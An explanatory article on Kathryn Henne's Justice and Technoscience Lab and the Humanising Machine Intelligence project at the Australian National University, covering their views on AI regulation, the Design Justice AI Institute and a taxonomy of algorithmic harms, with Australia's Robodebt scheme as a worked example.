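# Kathryn Henne's Justice and Technoscience Lab and the Humanising Machine Intelligence project at the Australian National University

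## What the Justice and Technoscience Lab is and how it approaches regulation

The Justice and Technoscience Lab (JusTech) is a research group at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. Its members study how new technologies affect people who have little power over them, and how regulation could respond. "Technoscience" is a term from the social study of science for science and technology seen as a single activity that society shapes. Kathryn (Kate) Henne leads the lab and directs its home school, the School of Regulation and Global Governance (RegNet). She was also a chief investigator on Humanising Machine Intelligence, a separate ANU project on the ethics of AI led by the philosopher Seth Lazar.

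Henne received her doctorate in criminology, law and society from the University of California, Irvine, in 2011. ANU's research portal also lists graduate certificates in feminist studies, critical theory and the anthropology of medicine, science and technology, and a master's degree in kinesiology, the study of human movement. She later held a Canada Research Chair, a government-funded professorship, at the University of Waterloo in Ontario, and she has directed RegNet since 2020. Her research extends well beyond AI. In a profile from about 2020, West Virginia University described her subject as "biogovernance", which means governing populations and individuals through science and technology. Her projects then dealt with biometric checks on people seeking social assistance and the regulation of brain injury. *Violent Impacts* (2025), her book with Matt Ventresca, is about concussion.

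John and Valerie Braithwaite founded RegNet more than 25 years ago, according to its 2026 annual report. Its researchers use "regulation" to mean far more than statutes. They study how governments, institutions and other actors steer what happens in a society. John Braithwaite is best known in this field for responsive regulation, which he set out with Ian Ayres in 1992. Under that theory, a regulator starts with persuasion and moves up to penalties if persuasion fails, and persuasion works better because everyone knows the penalties are there. RegNet also teaches working regulators. Nearly 1,700 people had registered for its introductory course, The Professional Regulator, by the time of RegNet's 2024 report, about a year after the course launched.

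### Origins, members and work

Henne told Benjamin Hosking in an undated interview for ANU that she and her colleagues set up the lab in 2019 to support students who were worried about the unintended harms of emerging technologies. She became RegNet's director a year later. She did not say where the lab was set up, and it is unclear from the public record whether it began at Waterloo or at ANU. Her post before RegNet was the Waterloo chair, which suggests Canada. But ANU also lists her as the lead on a brain-injury project that ran from April 2017 to January 2021, so she had ties to Canberra throughout that period. By 2021 the lab was certainly at RegNet, because in that year's RegNet report Henne mentioned its findings on how people had adapted to changing rules during the pandemic.

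JusTech is more like a network than a laboratory. It has members at RegNet and, according to ANU, partnerships with scholars elsewhere in the university, at other Australian research organisations and overseas. Its members include Jenna Imad Harb, a research fellow at RegNet who studies humanitarian and welfare technology. According to her ANU profile, she took two degrees at Waterloo and then a doctorate in Canberra, which she began in February 2020. Another member, Marie-Eve Loiselle, works at Macquarie Law School in Sydney. Renee Shelby, a sociologist of technology, was a visiting fellow of the lab while she held a postdoctoral post at Northwestern University in the United States, according to her author profile at The Conversation. RegNet has also worked with American and South African universities on the Design Justice AI Institute, a two-week programme.

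The lab's stated purpose is to understand how, in the words of RegNet's *Justice and Technoscience Lab* page, "power asymmetries affect technoscience in practice", and to guide regulators in responding to them. For example, a government department can choose, configure and switch off the software that a welfare claimant's payments depend on, while the claimant can do none of those things. ANU adds that the lab wants new technologies to be accessible, secure and properly regulated, so its members do not simply oppose them.

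Henne says the lab is "agnostic to the individual technology". It works on AI, climate finance, neurotechnology (devices that read or alter activity in the nervous system) and digital public infrastructure (the shared systems that public services run on, such as those for identity and payments). Across these areas, the lab asks who is harmed when a system works badly and whether anyone in charge saw it coming.

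The lab's researchers do their own studies of people who live with a technology, and they pull together the large, scattered literature on bias and discrimination in algorithms. They then translate both for policymakers and engineers, many of whom have no background in social science. Henne gives this translation a lot of weight. An engineer can measure how often a program wrongly flags a benefit claim, but that percentage doesn't measure the weeks a claimant then spends without money, trying to prove the program wrong. Henne helped develop a taxonomy of algorithmic harms, which is one attempt to describe such effects in a form that a design team can use. The lab also tries to bring civil society groups into the work.

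Henne links this attention to affected people to her childhood. According to Hosking, she grew up in a small, comparatively poor Pennsylvania town, 500 metres from one of the largest landfills in the United States, and saw that industry harmed some racial groups more than others while government seldom stepped in. She has since returned to do research there. The area now has large solar and data-centre developments, and residents again have to ask who benefits from them.

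### Why Henne doubts self-regulation

Some people favour soft law for AI, meaning codes and guidance without legal penalties, which would leave companies mostly to regulate themselves. Others want binding law of the kind the European Union has passed. Henne argued to Hosking against relying on soft law, because self-regulation is effective only in an industry with settled norms and values, whose members agree that they need to prevent harm. Even there, a government or third party often has to impose sanctions to maintain the norms. AI does not yet meet these conditions, so the recent growth of self-regulation in the industry offers little reassurance.

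She gave no examples, but other industries provide some. A company that polices itself needs norms to know what counts as a breach, and its rivals need them to call one out. Without sanctions, a company can sign a code and enjoy the reputation while avoiding the expense of complying. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's voluntary environmental and safety programme, which had no explicit penalties at the time. Its members cut their pollution no faster than other chemical firms, and if anything more slowly. American nuclear operators did better after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, when they set up a body to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, credits that body with real gains in safety. But the nuclear industry met both of Henne's conditions,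 because each operator knew that another accident anywhere could end the whole industry, and a federal regulator backed the inspectors.

Her claim that AI lacks such norms is more open to dispute, because AI has plenty of written ones. In *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines*, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 sets of principles and found that they converged on five ideas, including transparency, fairness and privacy, but differed widely on what those ideas meant and how to apply them. Standards bodies have since turned some of these ideas into procedures, such as ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. But an organisation can follow a procedure exactly and still do harm. Henne calls this danger ritualism, in which practice does not match "policy that looks great and says what to do".

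Much of the history of the term "ritualism" took place at RegNet. The sociologist Robert Merton used it in 1938 for people who stick to approved procedures after giving up on the goals behind them. John Braithwaite, Toni Makkai and Valerie Braithwaite (2007) applied it to regulation in *Regulating Aged Care*, a study of nursing homes. For example, if an inspector finds that residents are losing weight, the home might respond with a new written nutrition plan and a training session for staff. At the next inspection, every form could be complete even though the residents eat as badly as before. This is ritualism rather than fraud because nobody has lied, and it is hard to catch because the forms the inspector checks are in order.

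The same thing could happen with AI. The Australian government's policy on its own use of AI requires agencies to appoint "accountable officials". Maia Gould and Ellen O'Brien, two experts at ANU, argue that leadership on AI matters most in these appointments. An official who can stop a project provides a safeguard, but from outside the agency that official looks the same as one whose role is only a ritual of signing the annual statement.

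### Small harms at scale

Henne also complains that regulators, though good at spotting certain acute risks, are less well equipped for problems that "might seem minor but at scale could cascade". A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian is an acute failure, with a victim, a time and a place. Cascading problems are harder to see because each instance looks trivial or private.

Robodebt, a government scheme that began in 2015, is a notorious Australian example. It used arithmetic, not AI, to compare the income that welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with an average taken from their yearly tax records, and demanded repayment when the two did not match. The average was wrong for anyone with irregular work. Each demand looked like one person's dispute over a modest sum, but when the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at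 least A$1.7 billion from roughly 433,000 people.

Henne developed the point in February 2025 at a conference on AI, law and society that RegNet co-hosted at Macquarie University. Her talk was about "harmscapes", a term criminologists use for the changing landscape of harms that a society faces. According to RegNet's 2025 report, she criticised regulation that puts risk first, drew on people's experiences of AI-related harm, and outlined a way to capture harms across different places and scales. The EU's AI Act takes a risk-first approach, sorting systems into tiers by expected danger and placing most duties on the upper ones. This is a sensible way to ration a regulator's time, but systems in low tiers attract little scrutiny however many people they affect, and the tiers do not account for the combined effect of several low-risk systems on the same person.

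She also thinks AI governance could learn from aviation about how to encourage good practice, and about "when and how we should pause things". Both ideas have some basis in practice. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential scheme for American pilots and controllers to report their own mistakes and near misses, in return for some protection against penalties. Analysts can then find patterns in events that meant little individually, which Henne says is missing for AI. Aviation also had a pause in March 2019, when regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes had killed 346 people.

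The second lesson carries over less easily. A crash is impossible to miss, and a regulator knows where every aircraft of a given type is. People rejected for a job because of a scoring program may never learn that a program was involved, so they have nothing to report. The same model may also be used in thousands of products. Aviation already meets Henne's condition for self-regulation, since nobody in the industry disputes that crashes are bad. An industry that still argues about what counts as harm would have to settle some of that before a reporting scheme could work.

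### Lighter rules and the Australian case

Australia has recently moved towards the lighter option. In September 2024 the federal industry department proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, including testing, human oversight and record-keeping. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, urged it to hold off. The commission argued that existing law already covers most harms from AI, whatever the technology, because the harms are familiar ones. It said the government should first look for actual gaps in the law and adopt AI-specific rules only as a last resort. It also estimated that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over a decade. The National AI Plan of December 2025 largely takes this approach. It relies on existing laws and regulators, voluntary guidance and a new AI Safety Institute, and doesn't include a stand-alone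 AI act. Hosking describes the federal approach as still taking shape.

RegNet's founders offer a better argument for restraint than the economic one. In the 1990s John and Valerie Braithwaite compared nursing-home inspection in Australia, which then used 31 broad standards, with the American system of more than 500 specific ones. The Australian inspectors reached more consistent judgements. A long rulebook gives everyone more boxes to tick, so if ritualism is the danger, a detailed AI law could make it worse. Henne is aware of this kind of concern. She and her colleague Veronica Taylor wrote RegValue 1.0, a tool that measures a regulation's burden as well as its value, and piloted it with the government of the Australian Capital Territory.

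Her objection to self-regulation doesn't apply to much of what Australia does, since privacy, consumer and discrimination law all carry penalties that regulators can enforce. On the other hand, the nursing-home result favours broad standards that inspectors enforce on site, and voluntary guidance has no inspectors. Robodebt is the harder test for the Productivity Commission's view, because the scheme was illegal under existing law from the start and still ran for about four years. Recipients had to fight their debts one by one, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who examined the whole scheme in 2017, could only recommend changes. An AI statute might not have helped either, because officials had received legal advice against the plan before it began and went ahead anyway. The lack of anyone outside the department who could review all the cases together and order a halt seems to be a bigger problem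 than any shortage of rules. The AI Safety Institute can test systems and advise regulators, but it cannot impose penalties.

Henne nevertheless sees Australia as "uniquely equipped to support and pilot different regulatory models". She says it is a middle power with close relationships in Asia and the Pacific, where governments are starting to build sovereign AI (systems under their own national control) and will need rules for it. Australia was the first country to require plain packaging for tobacco, in 2012, and the first to bar under-16s from holding social media accounts, in December 2025. Both measures governed what companies could offer to people in Australia. But foreign companies build most of the AI that Australians use, and a country of fewer than 30 million people has little influence over how they build it. Australia has much more control over whether a welfare agency or police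 force may use AI, and on what terms, so a pilot regulating those uses would have the best chance of producing useful lessons for its neighbours.

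## Humanising Machine Intelligence and Henne's part in it

Humanising Machine Intelligence (HMI) began as an entry in a 2018 funding competition at ANU. The university's Grand Challenges scheme offered up to A$10 million for researchers from different disciplines to work together on one large problem. Four teams pitched in Canberra that September, and HMI went first, according to a blog post from the night, Higher Education Whisperer's *Humanising Machine Intelligence* (2018). The money went to a team that planned to export zero-carbon energy to Asia and the Pacific, and HMI was one of two runners-up. ANU's *Strategic Research Initiatives Governance Framework* (2023) records that the university gave both runners-up money to develop their projects, and that its colleges (ANU's faculties) then matched it.

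ANU put the budget at more than A$1.5 million a year for at least three years, which was large for a project led by a philosopher. Seth Lazar, then head of the School of Philosophy, led HMI from its public launch in August 2019. A year later, ANU (2020) said in a recruitment notice that HMI had ten chief investigators, nine research fellows and three doctoral students, from philosophy, computer science, political science, sociology and law. HMI held weekly research meetings, and each doctoral student had someone from another discipline on their supervisory panel.

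### The argument for building values in

HMI's founding argument starts from the claim that decision-making software cannot be morally neutral. When the project launched, Lazar said that AI has a "picture" of the world and a set of goals. People choose both the goals and the data behind the picture. ANU's *Humanising Machine Intelligence*, a short statement of purpose, adds that even a system's unintended consequences reflect its designers, because they show what the designers were indifferent to.

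Suppose a welfare department has a program that estimates the probability that a claim is fraudulent. The department must pick a cut-off above which it will stop payment. Call the harm of stopping an honest person's payment F, and the harm of missing a fraud M. To do the least harm on average, the department should stop payment whenever the probability is above F / (F + M). A cut-off of 20% therefore does the least harm only if a missed fraud is four times as bad as a wrongly stopped payment, and a cut-off of 80% only if it is a quarter as bad. Every cut-off implies some ratio between the two harms, even if the engineer who set it never thought about either.

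If values get into the software regardless, its makers should decide which ones they want before they build it. Lazar warned that the alternative was trial and error, "with potentially catastrophic results". The makers then have to express those values in terms a machine can act on, which is difficult. AI planning programs compare whole sequences of actions, and according to the 2020 notice, moral philosophy had no equivalent theory for sequences. A rule for single choices can go badly wrong when it is applied many times. If a self-driving car may take any manoeuvre with no more than a 1% risk of injuring someone, it could make a hundred manoeuvres that each carry a 1% risk, and it would more likely than not injure somebody.

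The argument also needs to specify whose values to use. ANU's launch publicity referred to "Australian values", which suggests an agreed set. But Lazar said that Australians disagree about morality and settle their disagreements through democracy, by which he meant public discussion, press scrutiny and review as well as voting. On this view, the values in a machine should be legitimate in the same way.

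The first step of this argument is hard to dispute, since any program that sorts people has to trade one kind of mistake against another. The later steps are weaker. Democracies rarely produce a verdict as precise as "four times as bad", so in practice an official or engineer will still choose the number. HMI's statement of purpose also presents only two options, morally defensible machines or immoral ones, and omits the option of not building the machine. HMI's researchers did take up that option in at least one case, when Lazar and two HMI colleagues called in The Conversation for a moratorium on face surveillance. MINT Lab, a research group that Lazar also leads, lists the article.

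### Smallset Timelines and other projects

HMI's members planned to find out what existing systems do, then answer the philosophical questions those systems raise, and finally design technology and institutions to match.

Smallset Timelines is the kind of tool the design stage called for. Before analysts can train a model, they have to clean the data by deleting duplicates, filling gaps and dropping records that don't fit the question. These decisions can change the result, but they are usually hidden in the code. In *Smallset Timelines*, Lucchesi, Kuhnert and colleagues (2022) proposed a figure that shows them and wrote free software to draw it. The team included the computer scientist Lexing Xie and the sociologist Jenny Davis.

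The figure looks like a comic strip of a small table. It shows snapshots of about 5 to 15 rows of the real dataset as the analyst cleans it, with colours marking the cells added, edited or deleted. Under each snapshot the analyst writes what changed and, ideally, why. The software can choose the rows, because an analyst could pick ones that make the cleaning look harmless. Its most thorough method considers only sets of rows that give every snapshot a change to show, and picks the most varied set. To measure variety, it labels each cell as unchanged, edited, added or deleted, counts the columns where the labels differ for every pair of rows, and adds up the counts. On 100 made-up records, a random choice of five rows missed one of the three cleaning steps.

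The paper's most telling example uses census survey data from California. Researchers who study fairness in machine learning often train models to predict whether a person earns more than a certain amount. The default settings of one tool for preparing this data drop anyone who earned US$100 or less or who reported no regular working hours. With those people excluded, 43.8% of the women were above a cut-off of US$36,000, but when Lucchesi and colleagues included them, the figure fell to 29.4%. Whether to include women without paid work is partly a question of values, and an analyst can decide it in one line of code without noticing. Different combinations of filter and cut-off also changed the gap between men and women in how often a simple model predicted a high income. That effect was statistically significant in California but not in Connecticut or Utah.

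Lucchesi and colleagues demonstrated the tool on two sets of real data but didn't test whether readers understand the figures better than code, or whether drawing them helps analysts make better decisions. The tool is only partly HMI's work. The Australian Research Council and CSIRO, the national science agency, supported the research, and Lucchesi and colleagues thank the HMI team for comments. Xie later presented the tool as one of the projects that HMI had "enabled or accelerated", according to UT Austin's talk announcement, *Humanising Machine Intelligence at the Australian National University* (2023).

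Another project in Xie's talk dealt with moral judgement. Philosophers often test principles on invented cases such as the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Xie's group studied a Reddit forum, "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a real quarrel and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. Tuan Dung Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-Life Moral Dilemmas*, sorted the stories into 47 topics and found that most combined at least two, such as family and money. This is useful to anyone who wants a machine to handle everyday moral problems, which rarely resemble the trolley problem. But the forum's users are not a representative sample of Australians or any other population. Their votes show what people argue about and where they split, and a designer would still have to decide how much weight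 to give the majority.

Some people associated with HMI doubted that machines should do moral reasoning for people at all. In her keynote lecture at the launch, the philosopher Shannon Vallor argued for technology that makes people better moral agents, according to ANU's *Public Talk*. This concern fit one of HMI's four research themes, which was how automation changes the people who use it. Lazar and Claire Benn, another HMI philosopher, asked whether people who hand moral decisions to software gradually lose the skill of making them. If they do, even a program with excellent values could leave its users worse at noticing when it goes wrong.

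### How HMI ended and what Henne did there

By April 2023 HMI had more than 40 members and Xie was its director. HMI later became the ANU Integrated AI Network, which Xie also directs. The clearest evidence of the change is ANU's profile of a doctoral student, *Xueyin Zha*, which describes the network as "formerly the Humanising Machine Intelligence Grand Challenge". The change probably came before 20 August 2024, when an ANU news item described members of Henne's lab as members of the network.

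The reason for the change is less clear. ANU had stopped running Grand Challenge competitions because the pandemic had hurt its finances, and HMI had passed the three years of funding that the university first promised. In its 2023 framework, ANU also suggested that it could convert a research initiative it was winding down into a "virtual network with a lower level of support". That would fit HMI, but ANU was writing about research initiatives in general. The new network is broader than HMI. ANU lists ethics and normative theory as one of the network's twelve research areas, alongside robotics, climate change and biomedicine.

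Little is on record about Henne's part in HMI. Her author profile at The Conversation lists her as a chief investigator, but the 2020 notice does not name the project's ten chief investigators, and it is unclear when she joined or which research theme she worked on. Her 2026 ANU profiles do not mention HMI but list her on the executive of its successor, the Integrated AI Network. The network also published Hosking's interview with her. Zha, a RegNet student who runs the network's interdisciplinary seminar, is another link between the two groups. But the three academics named on Zha's profile, probably her supervisors, include Xie and not Henne.

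Joint papers, shared doctoral students and HMI events involving Henne are hard to find, though there may have been some. It is therefore unclear from the public record whether either Henne or HMI influenced the other's research.

### Two questions about the same system

The two groups are still worth comparing because they would ask different questions about the same software. HMI's researchers asked what a morally defensible system would do, while JusTech's researchers ask who holds power over the system and who bears its burdens.

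The best case for HMI's question is that somebody at the welfare department has to pick the cut-off. If claimants suffer from the department's mistakes and have no say in them, that is a reason to set the cut-off high, but the engineer still needs to know how high. If it is too high, undetected fraud could take money from other claimants. A fairer distribution of power would not remove this problem, because claimants would still have to choose a cut-off if they ran the department themselves.

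The best argument for JusTech's question is that a well-chosen cut-off protects nobody if the department can ignore it. Officials had legal advice against Robodebt from the start, so it did not fail because of a difficult moral problem. A Smallset Timeline would have made the averaging error easy to see by showing a student's summer wages turned into equal fortnightly amounts. But the officials already knew that they were averaging, and the recipients, who needed the Timeline, had no power to demand it.

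Lazar's appeal to democracy doesn't fully answer this. The governing coalition that introduced Robodebt won two federal elections while the scheme was running. Welfare recipients are a minority, and a majority can keep voting for rules that are hard on them. Lazar could reply that elections are only part of what he meant by democracy, and that Robodebt failed on review. That seems right, but it means a defensible system depends on courts, ombudsmen and journalists at least as much as on its designers, which brings HMI's position close to JusTech's.

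HMI's researchers partly accepted this. The 2020 notice distinguished using power justly, to do the right things, from using it legitimately, which also requires responding to the will of the people governed. In March 2021 Lazar taught a tutorial on power at FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness in computing, according to ANU. The groups differed more in where they started, since HMI's plan went from principles to design, while JusTech's researchers begin with the people affected. It makes sense to ask JusTech's question first, because if the department shouldn't have the program at all, the cut-off doesn't matter. If the program is justified, someone still has to do HMI's kind of work on it.

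### The Design Justice AI Institute

Design justice is an attempt to ask both questions at once. People whom designers usually leave out help lead the design and examine who will gain and who will lose from it. Henne helped organise the Design Justice AI Institute, a programme on applying this approach to generative AI, held at the University of Pretoria in South Africa from 30 June to 13 July 2024.

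The Mellon Foundation, an American funder of the arts and humanities, gave the project US$250,000, and Lauren Goodlad of Rutgers University led it, according to UConn Today's *Design Justice AI Initiative Encourages International Collaboration on Emerging Questions*. The other organisers came from Pretoria, ANU, the University of Connecticut and Wayne State University, and included Katherine Bode, a literary scholar at ANU. Bode (2023), in *CFP*, circulated a call for participants that offered funded places to advanced graduate students and to researchers within 12 years of their doctorates.

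Henne and Bode ran sessions on design justice in practice, racial and gender equity, and "decolonising" AI, according to ANU's *Innovative approaches to AI ethics at the Global Humanities Institute*. John Noel Viaña, a member of JusTech, drew on the humanities and anti-racist thought in a talk about whether mental health chatbots can and should be used, especially by people from racial and ethnic minorities. HMI's founding statement left little room for asking whether such tools should be used. Will Orr, also of JusTech, spoke about how people create datasets.

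Language was another concern. Vukosi Marivate, a partner in the project, holds the University of Pretoria's chair of data science and works on software for African languages. According to Social TV, the sociologist Kwesi Kwaa Prah argued in Pretoria that developers need to include African languages in AI to preserve the cultures that use them. Viaña agreed that generative AI could encourage the use of local and Indigenous languages, but he also came away more aware of its environmental damage and of the exploitation of workers in poorer countries, neither of which better language support would necessarily address.

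Henne's highlight was the "Discotech", short for "discovering technology", a format that community organisers in Detroit developed. Local people and institute participants tried out technologies together and discussed what they thought of them. This was probably the part closest to design justice as its supporters define it. But most of the programme was for academics, who had applied with research proposals. Learning what a community thinks of a tool also does not let that community decide how the tool works.

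The organisers planned a second phase to support laboratories that would put design justice into practice with community groups. Participants were also to produce teaching materials, experimental datasets and peer-reviewed articles, and ANU describes a digital repository of findings and research templates as a main outcome of the project. Recordings of the panel discussions are on YouTube. There is little public evidence yet of what the laboratories have done, or that the institute has changed how anyone built an AI system.

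## The taxonomy of harms from algorithmic systems

To work out who will bear a system's burdens, a design team first needs some idea of what those burdens could be. In *Sociotechnical Harms*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) sort the harms of algorithmic systems into five classes. They define an algorithmic system as software that ranks, predicts, decides or generates, along with the setting in which people use it. They posted the paper in 2022 and published a revised version in 2023 as *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*.

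Eleven people wrote the taxonomy, and nine of them gave Google as an affiliation. The first author, Renee Shelby, listed both Google and JusTech. Shalaleh Rismani listed Google Research and McGill University in Montreal. AJung Moon listed McGill, and Henne listed only ANU.

The authors define these harms as the "adverse lived experiences resulting from a system's deployment and operation in the world". They call the harms sociotechnical because software and social power relations produce them together. For example, research they cite found that speech recognition software had an average word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, or roughly 35 and 19 mistakes per hundred words. The effect of those mistakes depends on the setting. They are a nuisance when someone wants to play a song, but they could keep an applicant from getting a job if an employer uses the software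 to screen video interviews. A team therefore can't find the harm by inspecting the code alone, and the authors argue that technical fixes alone won't remove it.

Researchers had described many harms before 2022, but the descriptions were scattered across papers and used different names for similar things. Some taxonomies covered only one domain, such as social media, or one kind of model, such as image captioning. A list for one kind of model is of limited help to a team whose product ranks posts, recommends accounts and removes abuse. Other taxonomies sorted the ways systems fail, which helps an auditor find a fault but often doesn't show who it hurts. Shelby and colleagues wanted a single overview in shared terms. Henne sees this kind of translation for engineers as much of her lab's work.

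### How the authors built it

The taxonomy is based on a scoping review, a structured search that maps the literature in a field without combining the results into one estimate. The researchers searched from February to July 2022, starting with the ACM Guide to Computing Literature, a large database of computing research. They found 118 papers there, or 85 after removing duplicates, and 125 more sources by following citations and searching the work of non-profits and professional bodies. Of these 210 sources, they excluded 38 that were off-topic or had no full text available, which left 172.

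Two researchers independently read each source and recorded how it described harm. They gave each new kind of harm its own code and continued until further reading produced no new codes.

The authors then grouped the codes through "reflexive thematic analysis", a method in which researchers treat coding as interpretation and talk through their disagreements. They merged near-synonyms, such as "physical harm" and "physical injury". Where one term dominated a group, they named the category after it. They repeated the process three times.

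There was strong agreement in the literature on the meaning of three of the final classes: representational, allocative and quality-of-service harms. The interpersonal and social system classes came from the authors' own sorting, so another team could reasonably have drawn them differently. The method is also partly circular, because "allocative harm" and "representational harm" were among the eight initial search terms and the database search was bound to find papers that used them. That those papers mostly agreed on the definitions is still informative, but the prominence of the two terms in the sample is weak evidence of their prominence in the field.

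Finally, the authors consulted product and programme managers, software engineers, researchers who study users, and a group of AI ethicists and social scientists. They suggested sources and clearer wording, and tried the taxonomy on real or imagined projects. None of the four groups was made up of people harmed by algorithmic systems.

### The five classes

The taxonomy divides its five classes into 20 sub-types.

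| Class | When the harm occurs | Sub-types |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system reinforces the subordination of a social group | Stereotyping, demeaning, erasing or alienating groups; denying people the chance to identify themselves; treating social categories as natural |
| Allocative | A system withholds opportunities, resources or information from historically marginalised groups, in areas that affect material well-being | Opportunity loss; economic loss |
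| Quality-of-service | A system disproportionately fails for people because of their identity | Alienation; increased labour; loss of service or benefit |
| Interpersonal | Features of a technology damage relations between people or communities, or a person's sense of self and agency | Loss of agency or social control; technology-facilitated violence; diminished health and well-being; privacy violations |
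| Social system | The development or use of systems harms society | Information, cultural, political and civic, macro socio-economic, and environmental harms |

An image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" that disproportionately returned pictures of Black women caused a representational harm, because the results reinforced a prejudice about who belongs in an office. When housing advertisers targeted their ads by race, the people they left out had fewer homes to choose from, which was an allocative harm. Quality-of-service harm includes the extra work Black speakers do when they change how they talk so that a voice assistant will understand them.

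The authors' example of technology-facilitated violence, an interpersonal harm, is about a woman who had left a controlling partner. He began to appear wherever she went, and her car's air conditioning kept turning off. The car company's support line helped her discover that a second person was connected to the car's app. Social system harms are less direct and often build up over many uses. For example, automated accounts can give voters a false impression of consensus, and training and running AI models take a lot of energy and water.

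One system can cause several of these harms in sequence. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) offers a way to describe that sequence. Speech act theory is a philosophical account of what people do by speaking, such as promising or commanding, and of the effects that follow. Applied to software, it separates an output's immediate effects from later ones. The video-interview program causes a quality-of-service harm as soon as it garbles the applicant's answer. An allocative harm follows if the employer rejects the applicant because of the transcript.

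Other overlaps come from how the authors classified particular harms. "Doxxing", or publishing someone's private details to expose them, appears under both violence and privacy. A collision caused by unsafe software counts as an interpersonal harm, even if the system had no other contact with the victim. Damage to property is an environmental harm. The authors acknowledge grey areas and ask readers to consider several classes for each case. This works for a checklist, because listing a harm twice gives a team two chances to notice it. It would be a problem for anyone adding up harms, and the authors warn against using the taxonomy to quantify how much harm a system could do overall.

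### An illustration: Robodebt

Sorting the harms of Robodebt, which is not one of the paper's examples, shows how someone might use the classes. The facts come mainly from the royal commission into the scheme, which reported in July 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces much of the commission's overview.

The Department of Human Services ran the scheme and often averaged income over a full year. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then stopped work and received a benefit for the other 13 fortnights. The student would owe nothing, but averaging would show an income of A$500 in all 26 fortnights. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$300 a fortnight, the student would seem to have been overpaid A$100 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit, or A$1,300 in total. The department also added a 10% penalty, which would bring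 the demand to A$1,430.

The clearest harm is economic loss, which is allocative. The department deducted supposed debts from people's current benefits and could take their tax refunds. The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people. In *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, Schneider adds that some people felt pressured to borrow or draw on their retirement savings early to pay.

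Recipients also had to prove what they had earned as much as five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. This resembles "increased labour", a quality-of-service harm. But that class covers failures along lines of identity, such as race or disability, and income averaging failed people with uneven earnings, so a strict reading would exclude most of this harm. The class fits better where a disability kept someone from responding, and Schneider reports that the markers placed on vulnerable people's files to protect them often lapsed.

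Several harms belong in the interpersonal class. The department left its compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online, which reduced their control over their own cases. According to Schneider, the commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. These deaths would fall under the taxonomy's category of "diminished health and well-being", which also includes reputational damage.

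Representational harm is harder to attribute to the system. The penalty assumed that anyone with an averaged debt had failed to report income, and the commission found that Robodebt "made many people feel like criminals". But much of the stigma came from ministers, who presented the scheme as recovering money from the undeserving. The social system harms are clearer. Tribunal members repeatedly set debts aside because averaging could not prove them, and the department corrected those individual cases but kept averaging. The Senate committee report *Accountability and justice* concluded that the scheme had made people less willing to trust government services.

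The number of people harmed depends partly on which harms one counts. The Australian Prime Minister's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* put the number of victims at more than 500,000, well above the number who received refunds. A department that counted only wrongly collected money would have missed people who spent months disproving a debt they never paid.

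### What the classes leave out

The taxonomy would have been less useful for deciding whether to go ahead, because it does not cover how likely a harm is. In the department's 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact. This was one of the most alarming facts available before the launch, because it meant the department could expect the automated system to raise averaged debts against most people by default. By 27 January 2017, the system had done this to 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online version.

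The taxonomy also has no scale of severity. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI agents that use software tools, explains why a category can't stand in for one. An agent causes a privacy harm whether it puts private information in a draft or sends it to a stranger, but the user can delete the draft, while nobody can take back the sent information. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) proposes recording reversibility and duration along with the type of harm. By these measures, a debt that the government quickly cancels and refunds is mild compared with a death. These omissions are common in catalogues of this kind. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a much larger collection from MIT, also leaves out the frequency and severity of risks.

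The classes don't assign legal responsibility, so a team could list "human rights violations" as a possible harm without learning who had a duty to prevent them. Despite the early legal advice against Robodebt, the proposal that went to cabinet didn't mention averaging and claimed that no new legislation was needed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) dealt with duties more directly. Its 57 recommendations included a clear route to review for people affected by automated decisions, published rules and algorithms that independent experts could examine, and a body with the power to audit such systems.

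### The authors' replies to its limits

Shelby and colleagues drew mainly on academic work in English, and they acknowledge that this literature favours Western perspectives. They add that scholars may describe a harm differently from the people who suffer it, or miss it altogether. The reliance on computing research is less severe than it first looks, since 125 of the 210 candidate sources came from outside the database search and included work in sociology. In response to the other limitations, they describe the taxonomy as a starting point for later research with communities to improve, which is fair. But they designed it for practitioners with minimal knowledge of harms, who are the least likely to notice that one is missing.

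Shelby and colleagues also kept the number of classes small so that the taxonomy would be easy to use. They recognise that any classification directs attention towards some problems and away from others. In theirs, an engineer worried about a brake failure would have to look under "interpersonal". Abercrombie and colleagues argued that most taxonomies serve researchers and policymakers and are hard for the public to follow. In 2024 they proposed an alternative, described in *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), that gives physical and psychological harms their own categories. Shelby and colleagues had included both, but two levels down, where a hurried reader could miss them.

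Google's role is the most obvious reason for suspicion, because a company has an interest in how people define the harms of its products. In their discussion of limits, the authors rightly say that institutional priorities and access to resources shape computing research in general, but this doesn't address their own position. The taxonomy's contents are more reassuring. They include labour exploitation, environmental damage, election interference and undesired inferences about people, all harms that critics have attributed to large technology companies. The hairstyle example came from Google's own search engine.

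Any influence from the company's interests would be easier to see in what the authors chose to leave out. They offer no guidance on how to evaluate or control harms, and no threshold at which a team should stop. They explain that practitioners work in different roles and that prescribing too much would reduce useful differences between their methods. This is reasonable for a shared vocabulary, but it also lets a company adopt the whole taxonomy without committing to change or cancel anything, which leaves room for the ritualism that Henne worries about.

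### Use in 2025 and 2026

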